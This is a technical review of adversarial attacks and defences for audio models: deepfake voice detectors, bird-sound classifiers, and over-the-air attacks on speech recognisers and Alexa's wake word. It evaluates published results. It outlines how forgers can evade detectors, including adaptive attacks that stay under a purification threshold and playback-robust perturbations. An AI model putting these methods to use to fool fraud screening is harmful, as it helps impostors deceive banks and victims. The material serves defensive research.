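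## Deepfake detectors: training on several kinds of added noise

A forger can fool a deepfake detector by altering a fake recording. Unaltered fakes may also fool it if they come from a synthesiser developed after the detector was trained. In *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026) cite competitions in which leading detectors did much worse on unfamiliar synthesisers and recording conditions. They add that adversarial training offers no formal guarantee against unseen or adaptive changes.

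Adversarial training usually makes small changes to recordings in the training set, so it adds no fake speech from new synthesisers. A detector needs separate tests on altered recordings and on speech from new synthesisers, because success on one doesn't imply success on the other.

### PGD training with familiar synthesisers

A spoofing countermeasure is a detector that protects a speaker-verification system. *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of automatic speaker verification* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) showed that the FGSM and PGD attacks could fool detectors built for the ASVspoof 2019 challenge, a competition to detect fake speech. Attacks made on one detector also worked on others.

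Wu, Liu and colleagues then tried PGD-10 training on two convolutional detectors, SENet and a version of VGG, in *Defense against adversarial attacks on spoofing countermeasures of ASV* (2020). They trained each detector first on clean recordings and then on adversarial examples. They also tried smoothing the spectrogram with a median filter, which replaces each value with the middle value among its neighbours. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

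| Test | SENet, ordinary | SENet, adversarial | VGG, ordinary | VGG, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.97 | 99.75 | 99.99 | 99.99 |
| PGD-10 | 48.32 | 92.40 | 37.06 | 98.60 |
| PGD-10, then median filter | 82.00 | 93.74 | 92.72 | 98.96 |

These figures look far better than those for speaker recognition, but the attack was weak. The undefended SENet still classified nearly half the altered recordings correctly, whereas a successful attack should push accuracy towards 0%, even with only two possible answers.

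The attack's design may explain this. As published, it keeps a step only if the step lowers the loss for the wrong answer. After a failed step, the recording, gradient and step size are unchanged, so the attack repeats the same step and makes no progress for the rest of its ten steps.

Accuracy is also hard to interpret when most recordings are fake. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Hear You*, count about 12,000 real and 109,000 fake recordings in ASVspoof 2019. If Wu and colleagues' test set had similar proportions, a detector that called everything fake would score about 90% under any attack, and SENet's 7.6% error rate after training could mean that it accepted about 8% of the fakes or rejected about three quarters of the real speech.

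The size of the changes is uncertain too. Wu and colleagues allowed each value in the logarithmic spectrogram to change by up to 5, which is 5 dB if the values were in decibels but about 22 dB if they were natural logarithms of power. They don't describe converting the altered spectrogram back into sound, so some of their examples may not correspond to any possible recording.

The experiment tested only PGD, on speech from the synthesisers used in training, so it covered neither a new kind of attack nor a new source of speech. ASVspoof 2019 has a separate evaluation set with different synthesisers, but the experiment used the development set to keep the training and test data similar. *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2022) warns that the defence may do poorly against other attacks, and Lan and colleagues criticise the lack of adaptive attacks. The smoothing results in particular assume an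 attacker who doesn't know about the filter.

### Choosing the hardest attack

Kawa, Plata and Syga (2023) trained detectors on several attacks in *Defense against adversarial attacks on audio DeepFake detection*. Uddin, Khan and colleagues (2025) report in *SHIELD* that Kawa's team tested detectors including RawNet3, which works directly on the waveform, against white-box and transfer attacks.

They used LCNN, a light convolutional network, for the defence. Adversarial training from scratch did not converge, so they fine-tuned a trained detector for ten epochs. Training from scratch may have failed because the attack disrupts the weak features an untrained network is starting to learn before they become useful.

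Adaptive training keeps selecting the attack that is currently hardest for the detector. As the detector improves against one attack, another becomes the hardest and training switches to it. With a fixed mixture of attacks, training would continue on those the detector already resists.

Choosing one attack at a time can also reduce computation. With three attacks of ten steps each, it takes 11 pairs of forward and backward passes per batch, plus occasional tests to find the hardest attack. Making all three examples and training on the most damaging one takes 31 pairs.

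The method selects only from the attacks in its set, so its protection against other attacks depends on how much training on one kind of change helps against others. *DeePen* (2025) measured this with ordinary manipulations such as echo and background noise, which need no gradients. Each row of the table represents a detector trained on one manipulation, and the figures give the change in its score on each test.

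| Manipulation in training | Same manipulation | Echo | Gaussian noise | Autotune | Mean over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background music | +12.0 | +7.2 | +3.5 | −12.8 | +1.1 |
| Background noise | +4.1 | +2.9 | +13.0 | −7.8 | +2.1 |
| Amplitude modulation | +16.6 | +3.9 | +4.0 | −11.7 | +0.4 |
| Echo | +38.1 | +38.1 | +2.8 | +1.4 | +2.2 |

Training on background noise helped more against Gaussian noise than against background noise itself, which makes sense because the two are similar. But training on background music, background noise or amplitude modulation made the detector worse on autotuned speech. Average gains were small even when the detector improved a lot on the manipulation it was trained on. A training mixture therefore needs different kinds of manipulation, and several varieties of added noise may be too similar.

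*Robust Workflow Generation via Adversarial Learning for Audio Deepfake Detection* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) also concentrates on the hardest changes when training a system called ROGUE. ROGUE uses a large language model to choose which existing detectors to run on a recording and to combine their results. During training, a second component picks a manipulation at random and raises the probability of picking those that cause the most errors. It gave high probabilities to pitch shifting, time stretching, rounding of sample values and two codecs (Opus and EnCodec), and low probabilities to Gaussian noise and inserted silence.

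ROGUE averaged 91% accuracy on manipulated recordings, compared with 88% for a version optimised without this component. The gains were larger on the hard cases, such as time-stretched speech (from 68% to 77%) and speech compressed with EnCodec (from 62% to 67%).

Li and colleagues also left one hard manipulation out of training at a time. Average accuracy fell from 74% to 68% without EnCodec but stayed at 74% without rounding. The 74% matches ROGUE's average on the five hard manipulations, where its accuracy on EnCodec was 67%. If the reported accuracy is that average, a fall to random guessing on EnCodec alone would lower it by only 3.4 points, so training on EnCodec probably helped with the other manipulations too. Training on rounding apparently added nothing beyond what training on the others provided.

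This is useful evidence about choosing a mixture, but ROGUE uses preset manipulations, and its training changes how the language model uses the detectors while leaving the detectors' weights unchanged. Attacks that use gradients computed through those detectors would be a harder test.

### Training on high frequencies

Zhang and colleagues chose the training attack based on what the detector relies on. They found that RawNet3 depended heavily on frequencies above about 4,000 Hz, which an attacker can change without listeners noticing much. Filtering out these frequencies would not work, because they also contain much of the evidence that speech is fake.

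Their method, frequency-selective adversarial training (F-SAT), makes each example as follows:

1. Convert the waveform into a spectrogram and separate the magnitudes from the phases.
2. Use PGD to change the magnitudes between 4,000 and 8,000 Hz, leaving lower frequencies and all phases alone.
3. Combine the new magnitudes with the original phases and convert them back into a waveform.
4. Train on the original and altered waveforms, with a separate weight for the loss on the altered one.

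Every input to the network is an actual waveform, whereas Wu and colleagues' experiment used spectrograms. In a trial on a tenth of the data, giving the altered recordings a weight of 0.1 worked best.

In their main test, Zhang and colleagues applied PGD to the waveform and to the spectrogram magnitudes, averaging the spectrogram results over four frequency ranges. The table gives percentage accuracy on real and fake speech. "Random changes" means training with a mixture of ordinary alterations, such as noise and filtering, without searching for the worst case.

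| Training | Clean: real / fake | Waveform attack: real / fake | Spectrogram attack: real / fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1 / 75.9 | 97.9 / 3.5 | 80.4 / 8.3 |
| Random changes | 97.6 / 94.7 | 74.7 / 66.1 | 63.0 / 57.3 |
| Random changes and waveform adversarial training | 94.7 / 82.5 | 87.1 / 12.4 | 66.5 / 15.2 |
| Random changes and F-SAT | 97.5 / 96.4 | 90.2 / 88.0 | 93.3 / 91.5 |

F-SAT raised accuracy on fake speech altered by the waveform attack from 66.1% to 88.0%, although it had not used that attack in training. Zhang and colleagues call the attack unseen because it can change every frequency and the phases. But they observe that waveform attacks tend to add high-frequency noise, so this one probably overlaps with the training attack more than the term "unseen" implies.

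The test also used weak attacks. The waveform budget was 0.0001, a twentieth of the 0.002 common in the speaker experiments, and the average SNR was 58.4 dB. PGD took only two steps of 0.00004, so unless it started from a random point, it could change a sample by at most 0.00008, which is less than the budget allowed.

The undefended model's results are another reason for caution, because its accuracy on real speech was higher under the waveform attack (97.9%) than on clean recordings (96.1%). An attack should lower that accuracy. This one was very effective on fakes, but it seems to have pushed real speech toward the correct label. A test with PGD-100 at several budgets would show whether F-SAT's advantage holds against a stronger search.

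Adversarial training on waveforms left the detector catching only 12.4% of fakes under the waveform attack, far fewer than training with random changes alone. This is surprising because PGD training on waveforms worked in the speaker experiments. Zhang and colleagues suggest that waveform attacks disrupt too many of the features that separate real speech from fake.

The choice of frequencies doesn't seem to be the main reason for F-SAT's advantage over waveform training. When F-SAT was applied to the whole range from 0 to 8,000 Hz, average accuracy on real and fake speech under the waveform attack was 88.7%, almost the same as the 89.1% for 4,000 to 8,000 Hz. Restricting the range mostly helped with clean fakes, where accuracy rose from 81.8% to 96.4%. The main reason could be that F-SAT leaves the phases alone, or that the waveform training used unsuitable settings.

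### Speech from new synthesisers

The clean results also measure performance on unfamiliar synthesisers, since the fake speech in these tests came from seven sources absent from training. Random changes raised accuracy on this speech from 75.9% to 94.7%. F-SAT added another 1.7 points, a much smaller gain than it made under attack. Waveform adversarial training lowered accuracy to 82.5%.

Variety in the training data mattered more. Zhang and colleagues trained detectors on about 1.3 million recordings, including 640,000 fakes from 40 sources, and found that removing the high-quality fakes significantly reduced accuracy.

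ROGUE's results were similar. Li and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on eight others without added manipulations. Its average accuracy was 95%, compared with 92% for the version without adversarial training. But two specialised detectors, used alone, averaged 97%. This shows that a strong detector can do better without ROGUE, but not that adversarial training is useless for detecting speech from new synthesisers, because the two detectors may have been trained on more varied speech.

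Average accuracy on a few new synthesisers gives no guarantee about the next one. Kushnir and colleagues propose a way to bound a detector's error rate on any synthesiser that a tester can run. Let Z be the probability that the detector assigns to the correct answer, so that it makes an error when Z is below 1/2. For any negative number t,

P(Z < 1/2) ≤ E[e^(t(Z − 1/2))]

This holds because the exponential is greater than 1 whenever the detector is wrong and positive otherwise, so its average is at least the error rate. The tester estimates this average by taking the highest average from several batches of random texts and voices and increasing it by a safety factor. The bound then holds with high probability.

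Kushnir and colleagues describe this as verification against unseen synthesisers, but the tester still needs samples from each one. The bound also assumes random samples, whereas a forger can make many recordings and keep the best. If 1% of a synthesiser's recordings fool the detector, and the errors are independent, a forger who makes 100 recordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it.

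### Attacks made by another network

Uddin and colleagues tested a kind of attack that adversarial training on added noise had not covered. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to rewrite fake speech while a second network learns to distinguish the result from real speech. The three parts of the generator's loss train it to keep the new waveform close to the original, make it resemble real speech, and fool a group of existing detectors. Once trained, the generator rewrites a recording in a single pass, without computing gradients for that recording.

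Uddin et al. used three generators and compared their defence, SHIELD, with those of Wu et al. and Kawa et al. The figures are average accuracy in per cent under the three attacks.

| Defence | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild | HalfTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (SENet) | 68.34 | 53.11 | 57.54 |
| Kawa and colleagues (LCNN) | 85.12 | 60.44 | 60.22 |
| SHIELD | 98.78 | 98.62 | 98.85 |

In-the-Wild contains speech from interviews and online media, and HalfTruth contains recordings that are only partly fake. The LCNN defence did reasonably well on ASVspoof 2019 but poorly on the other two datasets. Seven undefended detectors averaged about 60%, 38% and 51% on the three datasets, so both older defences scored higher than the average undefended detector. But the comparison doesn't include undefended versions of SENet and LCNN, so some of the difference may be due to the networks rather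 than the defences.

SHIELD passes each recording through a second generator and gives the detector both the original and the output. Uddin and colleagues reason that a recording already processed by a GAN will resemble its output more closely than real speech will resemble its own. The detector learns to use this difference.

SHIELD had an important advantage in the comparison because it learned from GAN-altered speech, whereas the other two methods were designed for added noise. Its scores in the table come from "mismatch" tests, in which the attack and the defence use different generators, but the detector may still have been trained on speech altered by the attacking generator. A fairer test of unseen attacks would leave the attacking generator out of the training data.

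The attacks also were not adaptive, because Uddin and colleagues trained the generators to fool ordinary detectors, not SHIELD. An attacker who included SHIELD among the target detectors could train a generator to hide the similarity SHIELD relies on. The results are good evidence that training on added noise may not protect against GANs, but much weaker evidence that SHIELD would resist an attacker who targets it.

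### Cleaning the recording instead

Another approach leaves the detector unchanged and removes the attack from the recording first. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) does this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noisy data back into clean data. Adding random noise to a spectrogram hides the attacker's small changes, and the model then removes most of them along with the noise.

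Strong cleaning can also remove the faint traces that reveal fake speech. The DGAP method therefore cleans each recording lightly first and checks how much the detector's score changes. A large change suggests an attack, so DGAP then cleans the original recording strongly. Otherwise, the detector judges the unaltered recording.

Kayhan and Yan compared DGAP with nine other defences. They left out adversarial training because they assume that the detector can't be retrained. They tested the defences against PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.005, PGD with an L2 budget of 1.0, and the Carlini-Wagner attack. They had tuned DGAP on the same three attacks, so its scores don't measure how well it handles unseen attacks.

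The paper tests an adaptive attack on two detectors, AASIST and RawGAT-ST. The table gives the EER in per cent under PGD with the L-infinity budget. "Fixed diffusion" means cleaning every recording by the same amount.

| Defence | AASIST, standard | AASIST, adaptive | RawGAT-ST, standard | RawGAT-ST, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.92 | 64.17 | 21.04 | 23.33 |
| Rounding sample values | 4.08 | 16.67 | 9.16 | 20.00 |
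| Fixed diffusion | 9.17 | 26.67 | 9.25 | 14.17 |
| DGAP | 4.25 | 25.00 | 4.33 | 13.33 |

The adaptive attack kept the change in the detector's score just below the level that triggers strong cleaning. DGAP flagged only about a third of attacked recordings under this attack, down from over 90% in the standard tests. Its EER rose about sixfold on AASIST and threefold on RawGAT-ST. Rounding the sample values did better than DGAP on AASIST but worse on RawGAT-ST.

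A stronger adaptive attack might do more damage. Kayhan and Yan averaged gradients over eight random runs of the defence at each of 20 steps, whereas Chen and colleagues needed 50 to 275 runs for their randomised speaker defences. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that more steps or more averaging could widen the gap. The adaptive test was also small, with only 120 real and 120 fake recordings.

The EER also understates how vulnerable a detector with a fixed threshold is. On the undefended RawGAT-ST, the Carlini-Wagner attack got 97.9% of fakes past its existing threshold, yet the EER was only 20.70%. The attack probably raised the fakes' scores just enough to pass, leaving them below the scores of most real speech. The EER is calculated at a higher threshold, which catches many of these fakes. DGAP's results could have the same problem, so its low EERs do not show how many fakes would get past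 a fixed threshold.

Purification takes more computing each time someone uses the detector. On a workstation graphics card, DGAP took an average of 8 to 15 seconds for an unattacked recording and 31 to 52 seconds for an attacked one. Adversarial training adds no such delay, so a bank that screens calls as they happen may prefer it, while an investigator examining a single recording could wait.

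## Bird recordings: when adversarial training helps on unfamiliar data

In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues found that adversarial training improved bird-sound classifiers' results on unaltered recordings made in unfamiliar conditions. By contrast, it did little to help deepfake detectors recognise speech from new synthesisers, and it made classifiers of environmental sounds worse on ordinary recordings.

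Heinrich and colleagues used BirdSet, a public benchmark. Its training recordings come from Xeno-Canto, a collection where a clip typically features one clearly audible bird. Its test recordings come from fixed recorders in the field, which pick up background noise and several species calling at once. The seven test sets cover 21 to 132 species each, from places as different as the Amazon and Hawaii. For each test set, they trained separate networks on only the species it contains, so a poor result can't be due to species missing from the training data.

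Both networks use ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and have about 88 million parameters. One adds an ordinary output layer. The other, AudioProtoPNet, compares parts of a recording with 20 learned patterns per species, called prototypes, so a biologist can see what an answer is based on.

A field recording can contain several species, so the main measure is class mean average precision (cmAP). For each species, the researchers rank all clips by the network's score for that species. At each clip that contains the species, they calculate the share of clips up to that rank that contain it, and then they average these shares. If two clips contain the species and rank first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, which average 0.75. The cmAP is the mean of these averages over all species, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

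### Attacking the output or the embedding

Heinrich and colleagues trained against FGSM attacks on the mel spectrogram, with an L-infinity budget of 0.1. They had divided the spectrogram values by the standard deviation, about 13, so the budget equals about 1.3 dB if the original values were in decibels.

They compared two versions. Output-space training uses changes that raise the classification loss. Embedding-space training ignores the labels and uses changes that turn the network's internal features away from those of the original clip. In both cases, the network then minimises

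L(f(x), y) + L(f(x + δ), f(x))

where f(x) is the network's answer. The second term compares the answer for the altered clip with the network's own answer for the original, instead of with the correct labels.

Before each update, the method also shifts each layer's weights by up to 0.5% of their size in a direction that raises the loss. This favours weights that still give a low loss when changed slightly. It also adds a little random noise to the weights while making the adversarial examples.

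That noise may matter a great deal in embedding-space training. For an unaltered clip, the difference in features is zero and so is its gradient, which leaves FGSM no direction to step in. The random noise creates a small difference, but the direction of the step then depends largely on the noise. This could make embedding-space training weaker unless the attack also starts from a random point.

### Results in unfamiliar places

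The table gives cmAP on unaltered field recordings.

| Test recordings | ConvNeXt, ordinary | ConvNeXt, embedding | ConvNeXt, output | AudioProtoPNet, ordinary | AudioProtoPNet, embedding | AudioProtoPNet, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Hawaii | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
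| High Sierra Nevada | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Europe | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Northeastern United States | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Sierra Nevada | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Output-space training raised the mean for both networks and never lowered a result by more than 0.01. These gains were over ordinary training that already included common forms of augmentation, namely random background noise, volume changes, masking and mixed clips.

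A simpler measure, the share of clips in which the network's top-scoring species was present, improved less. It rose from 56% to 57% for ConvNeXt and from 54% to 57% for AudioProtoPNet. For ConvNeXt, it rose from 50% to 59% in the Amazon but fell from 61% to 53% in the High Sierra Nevada. Someone who needs one best guess per clip would therefore gain less than someone who searches a large archive for a particular species.

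Heinrich and colleagues also asked whether adversarial training helps most where the test recordings differ most from the training recordings. They measured this difference with the features of another bird-sound model, Perch v2. The rank correlation between the difference and the gain was 0.75 for embedding-space training and 0.43 for output-space training. This is weak evidence, because with only seven test sets a correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. Averaged over the two networks, the gain from output-space training was largest on the recordings from the northeastern United States, although their measured difference was among the smaller ones.

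### Robustness to deliberate attacks

The researchers then attacked the networks with PGD-10, aimed at either the output or the embedding. They report a score equal to exp(1 − clean cmAP / cmAP under attack), which is 1 if the attack does not lower cmAP. The score falls faster than cmAP. A network that keeps half its cmAP scores 0.37, and one that keeps a fifth scores 0.02.

| Network and training | Embedding attack, 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Output attack, 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.2 |
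|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| ConvNeXt, embedding | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| ConvNeXt, output | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| AudioProtoPNet, ordinary | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| AudioProtoPNet, embedding | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
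| AudioProtoPNet, output | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

At a budget of 0.001, the embedding attack had almost no effect on any network, with scores of 0.99 or 1.

Output-space training protected both networks against embedding attacks better than embedding-space training did, even though it never used those attacks. This was not a severe test, because the embedding attack, like FAKEBOB and SirenAttack in the speaker experiments, only used a new method to search the same set of small changes as in training.

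None of the networks withstood the output attack. At an attack budget of 0.05, half the training budget, every score was below 0.01, so the networks kept less than about 18% of their cmAP. One-step training is a likely reason, since FGSM training also failed against PGD in the speaker experiments. Heinrich and colleagues don't report results under FGSM, which would show whether the networks could at least resist the attack they were trained on.

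Adversarial training made the prototypes more stable. Another test used an attack designed to make a clip's features match a randomly chosen prototype, which could give a biologist a false explanation. With an attack budget of 0.1, AudioProtoPNet's score was 0.18 after ordinary training, 0.26 after embedding-space training and 0.52 after output-space training.

The networks therefore improved on natural recordings but remained easy to fool with deliberate attacks. A conservation group monitoring a forest may care only about the improvement, because it is unlikely to face such attacks.

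### Why worst cases might help with natural changes

Suppose a classifier recognises a species partly by a faint hiss that happens to be common in its training clips. An FGSM attack can alter the hiss with a very small change, so adversarial training makes the network rely on it less. The network then makes fewer errors on field recordings without the hiss. Heinrich and colleagues argue more generally that training on worst cases produces features that vary less when the input changes.

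The same process can lower accuracy when the test recordings resemble the training recordings, because the hiss would still have been a useful clue. This may be part of why adversarial training harmed the environmental-sound classifiers, and why training on worst-case filters raised a deepfake detector's error on unaltered speech. Researchers disagree about whether the loss is unavoidable. Heinrich and colleagues cite studies that found an inherent trade-off, as well as work arguing that a locally Lipschitz classifier can be both accurate and robust. Such a classifier satisfies

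‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖ ≤ C · ‖d‖

for small changes d, so a small constant C keeps the answer stable.

This inequality offers little assurance about natural changes, which can far exceed the training budget. Wind can easily raise parts of a spectrogram by 20 dB, compared with a budget of 1.3 dB. Applying the theory to such changes would require assuming that resistance to small changes carries over to large ones of a different shape.

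### What else could explain the gain

Heinrich and colleagues chose the budget using an eighth set of field recordings, from the Powdermill Nature Reserve. That choice is a reason to doubt that the altered inputs caused most of the improvement.

| Training | None | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, embedding | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| ConvNeXt, output | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
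| AudioProtoPNet, embedding | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| AudioProtoPNet, output | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

With output-space training, a budget of 0.001 already gave at least two thirds of the best gain. With embedding-space training, increasing the budget 100-fold made almost no difference. If the networks were learning to ignore natural variation by training on altered clips, the size of the alterations should matter more.

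The shifted weights are another possible cause. They act as regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, and ordinary training did not use them. Heinrich and colleagues did not test the shifted weights without altered clips, or replace the FGSM changes with random ones of the same size. Those two training runs would show whether the network benefited from worst-case changes, from any small noise, or mainly from the shifted weights.

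Heinrich and colleagues used labelled field recordings to choose the budget for adversarial training but made no similar adjustment to ordinary training, which gave adversarial training an advantage. This advantage probably explains little of the gain, since nearly any budget worked. They trained each network five times and kept the version with the lowest validation loss, but do not report how much the five differed. This makes the role of chance harder to judge, and gaps of 0.01 in the main table may mean nothing. Both networks also use the ConvNeXt design and classify bird sounds, and the researchers acknowledge that the benefit may not transfer to other kinds of sound.

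### Changing high frequencies to detect new deepfakes

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) claim a similar benefit for deepfake detection in *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*. Their detector uses the speech-recognition model Whisper, with the encoder's weights fixed. They trained it on about 76,000 real and 633,000 fake recordings in English and Chinese, then tested it on 50,000 fakes from commercial speech services that were not represented in the training data.

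Their method, mel-band adversarial perturbation (Mel-BAP), runs PGD-5 on the mel spectrogram but changes only the bands from 4,000 to 8,000 Hz. It resembles F-SAT but doesn't turn the altered spectrogram back into a waveform, so some of its examples may not match any possible sound. The detector trains on both the original and the altered spectrogram. Cui and colleagues also added a module called AAFI, which compresses the encoder's features to several different sizes and selects among them for each recording.

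| Version of the smaller detector | EER on the new services |
|---|---|
| Neither addition | 1.19% |
| PGD on low frequencies only | 1.28% |
| PGD on all frequencies | 1.15% |
| Mel-BAP | 0.91% |
| AAFI | 0.91% |
| Mel-BAP and AAFI | 0.53% |
| Random noise, speed and volume changes | 2.33% |

The adversarial part lowered the EER by 0.28 points when used alone and by 0.38 points when added to AAFI, so it accounts for roughly half of the total 0.66-point improvement. With this many recordings, the choice of test clips would typically shift an EER near 1% by about 0.05 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain a drop of 0.28 points. But Cui and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs.

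On a larger version of Whisper, Mel-BAP lowered the EER only from 0.95% to 0.87%. With a single attack step, the EER rose to 1.02%, although one-step training had helped the bird classifiers. Cui and colleagues estimate that five steps add 115% to training time, which is surprisingly little for a detector whose encoder is fixed.

Ordinary PGD on all frequencies hardly helped, so the benefit seems to depend on which frequencies are changed. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because ordinary PGD had the same budget per value but can alter about four times as many values, so its total change can be twice as large in the L2 norm. It might have helped more with a smaller budget.

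### How much random noise can do

The random changes in the table are a poor comparison for Mel-BAP. They included playing speech at 0.5 to 1.5 times its normal speed and changing its volume by up to 15 dB, which are much larger changes than Mel-BAP's small adjustments. They also raised the detector's EER on recordings with the same kinds of distortion from 3.57% to 4.68%, while Mel-BAP lowered it to 2.44%. Training on a distortion normally helps against it, so the random changes may have been too strong or the training settings unsuitable.

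A better control would add random changes of up to 0.01, the Mel-BAP budget, to the same high-frequency bands. Cui and colleagues don't report this test, so we can't tell from their results how much of the 0.28 points comes from searching for the worst case.

Astrid, Ghorbel and Aouada (2024), in *Targeted Augmented Data for Audio Deepfake Detection*, compared gradient-based changes with random noise. Their method is related to adversarial training, but its purpose is to give the detector more varied fakes to learn from. It takes one gradient step that moves a recording towards the point where the detector is undecided between real and fake, then labels the result as fake. They tested it on ASVspoof 2019 recordings made with speech-generation methods absent from training.

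Astrid and colleagues' detector, RawNet2, had an EER of 3.79% when trained without added fakes, 2.33% with fakes made using random noise, and 1.98% with fakes made by the gradient-based method. Random noise alone achieved about 80% of the gradient-based method's improvement. They tuned the strength of each method separately, so these figures compare the methods at their best settings instead of at equal strength. The missing random-noise control for Mel-BAP is therefore important, although this result doesn't prove that random noise would do as well.

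Cui and colleagues tested resistance to deliberate attacks separately, by running three on the complete system.

| Attack on the spectrogram | Budget | Undefended EER | Mel-BAP and AAFI EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 0.002 | 11.42% | 3.81% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 2.0 | 15.85% | 5.24% |
| PGD below 4,000 Hz, L-infinity | 0.005 | 22.10% | 7.93% |

The last attack is adaptive because it avoids the frequencies that Mel-BAP trained on. The complete system did much better than the undefended one, but there are no results for each part alone, so AAFI could account for some or most of the difference.

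The attacks also look weak. PGD raised the undefended AASIST detector's EER above 60% in Kayhan and Yan's experiment, but here no attack raised the undefended detector's EER above 22.10%. Both L-infinity budgets were smaller than the 0.01 used in training, and Cui and colleagues do not give the number of steps. An attack with 100 steps and the full 0.01 budget, run separately on the detector with Mel-BAP and the one with AAFI, would be a much better test of whether adversarial training made each detector harder to fool.

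## Sound classifiers: filters that imitate microphones and rooms

Nearly all the attacks described so far reached the model as digital files, but a smart speaker or a bank's phone line receives sound that has passed through a loudspeaker, a room, a microphone or a codec. According to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, most studies of attacks on voice systems leave these stages out. A model trained on digital examples may therefore learn to resist changes that would not survive playback, and may never be trained on the changes that playback makes.

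### What playback does to a small change

At moderate volumes, a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone together act roughly as a linear system. Engineers describe it with an impulse response h, which is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single click. If an attacker plays a recording x with an added change δ, the microphone records

r = h ∗ (x + δ) + w = h ∗ x + h ∗ δ + w

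Here w is background noise and ∗ is convolution, which adds up delayed and weakened copies of the sound. If a reflection from a tabletop travels 4.3 cm further than the direct sound, it arrives only 0.125 milliseconds later. But that is half a cycle at 4,000 Hz, so the reflection partly cancels the direct sound at that frequency.

The speech and the change go through the same path, so playback doesn't necessarily make the change quieter relative to the speech. Playback can still weaken the attack because PGD chose the direction of every small adjustment from the gradient at x. The model now receives something close to h ∗ x, where the gradient is different, so some of the adjustments may lower the loss instead of raising it.

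In *ReplayFactor*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) played the same speech through two loudspeakers and found that each weakened high frequencies differently, particularly above 4,000 Hz. F-SAT and Mel-BAP train on high frequencies, which may suit a detector that receives files, but an attacker who has to play a fake aloud has good reason to use lower frequencies.

Lossy codecs tend to discard small changes to the waveform. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that avoids this by making the change in a neural codec's compressed representation, which the codec preserves.

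### Attacks played aloud

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner predicted that others would find attacks that survive playback. Yakura and Sakuma did so later the same year, in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*. They attacked DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text model, by hiding one of three phrases in a four-second music clip. Their method simulated playback while searching for the change:

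1. Keep only the part of the change between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, which ordinary equipment reproduces well.
2. Convolve the altered clip with impulse responses drawn from a collection of 615, recorded in many different places.
3. Add random noise, and adjust the change so that it works on average over these conditions.

They then played the clips in a meeting room, half a metre from a microphone. For each combination of music and phrase, they found a clip that worked ten times out of ten. The changes were large, with SNRs between 0.2 and 13.4 dB. At 0.2 dB, the added sound has almost the same RMS as the music. The models in the speaker-recognition experiments trained on changes at about 30 dB, which are 7 to 31 times smaller relative to the recording. The difference may be smaller for classifiers, because making a classifier give any wrong answer is easier than making a speech-to-text model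 write a chosen phrase.

The impulse responses made the biggest difference to loudness. Without them, the attack on one phrase still worked, but only with changes louder than the music, at about −4 dB. Adding them allowed changes five to six times smaller in amplitude. The attacker may not need to measure the target room, since *Imperio* (2019) describes examples that work in many rooms without prior access to them.

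In *Adversarial Music*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2019) attacked Amazon's Alexa with guitar music meant to stop it from detecting its wake word. They couldn't compute Alexa's gradients, so they built an imitation from Amazon's publications and used PGD to adjust the pitch and volume of each note. When a laptop played the music, Alexa's detection rate fell from 92% to 10%. Other music at the same volume rarely affected detection. They report that the attack stopped working when they optimized the music without simulating a room, but they give no figures.

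The loudest music was at about the same level as the speaker's voice, 70 decibels. With the music at 40 decibels, Alexa still answered only three to five calls out of ten. Even this quiet music has little in common with a standard adversarial training example, which changes each sample of the voice recording individually, because it consists of plucked notes played from a separate loudspeaker.

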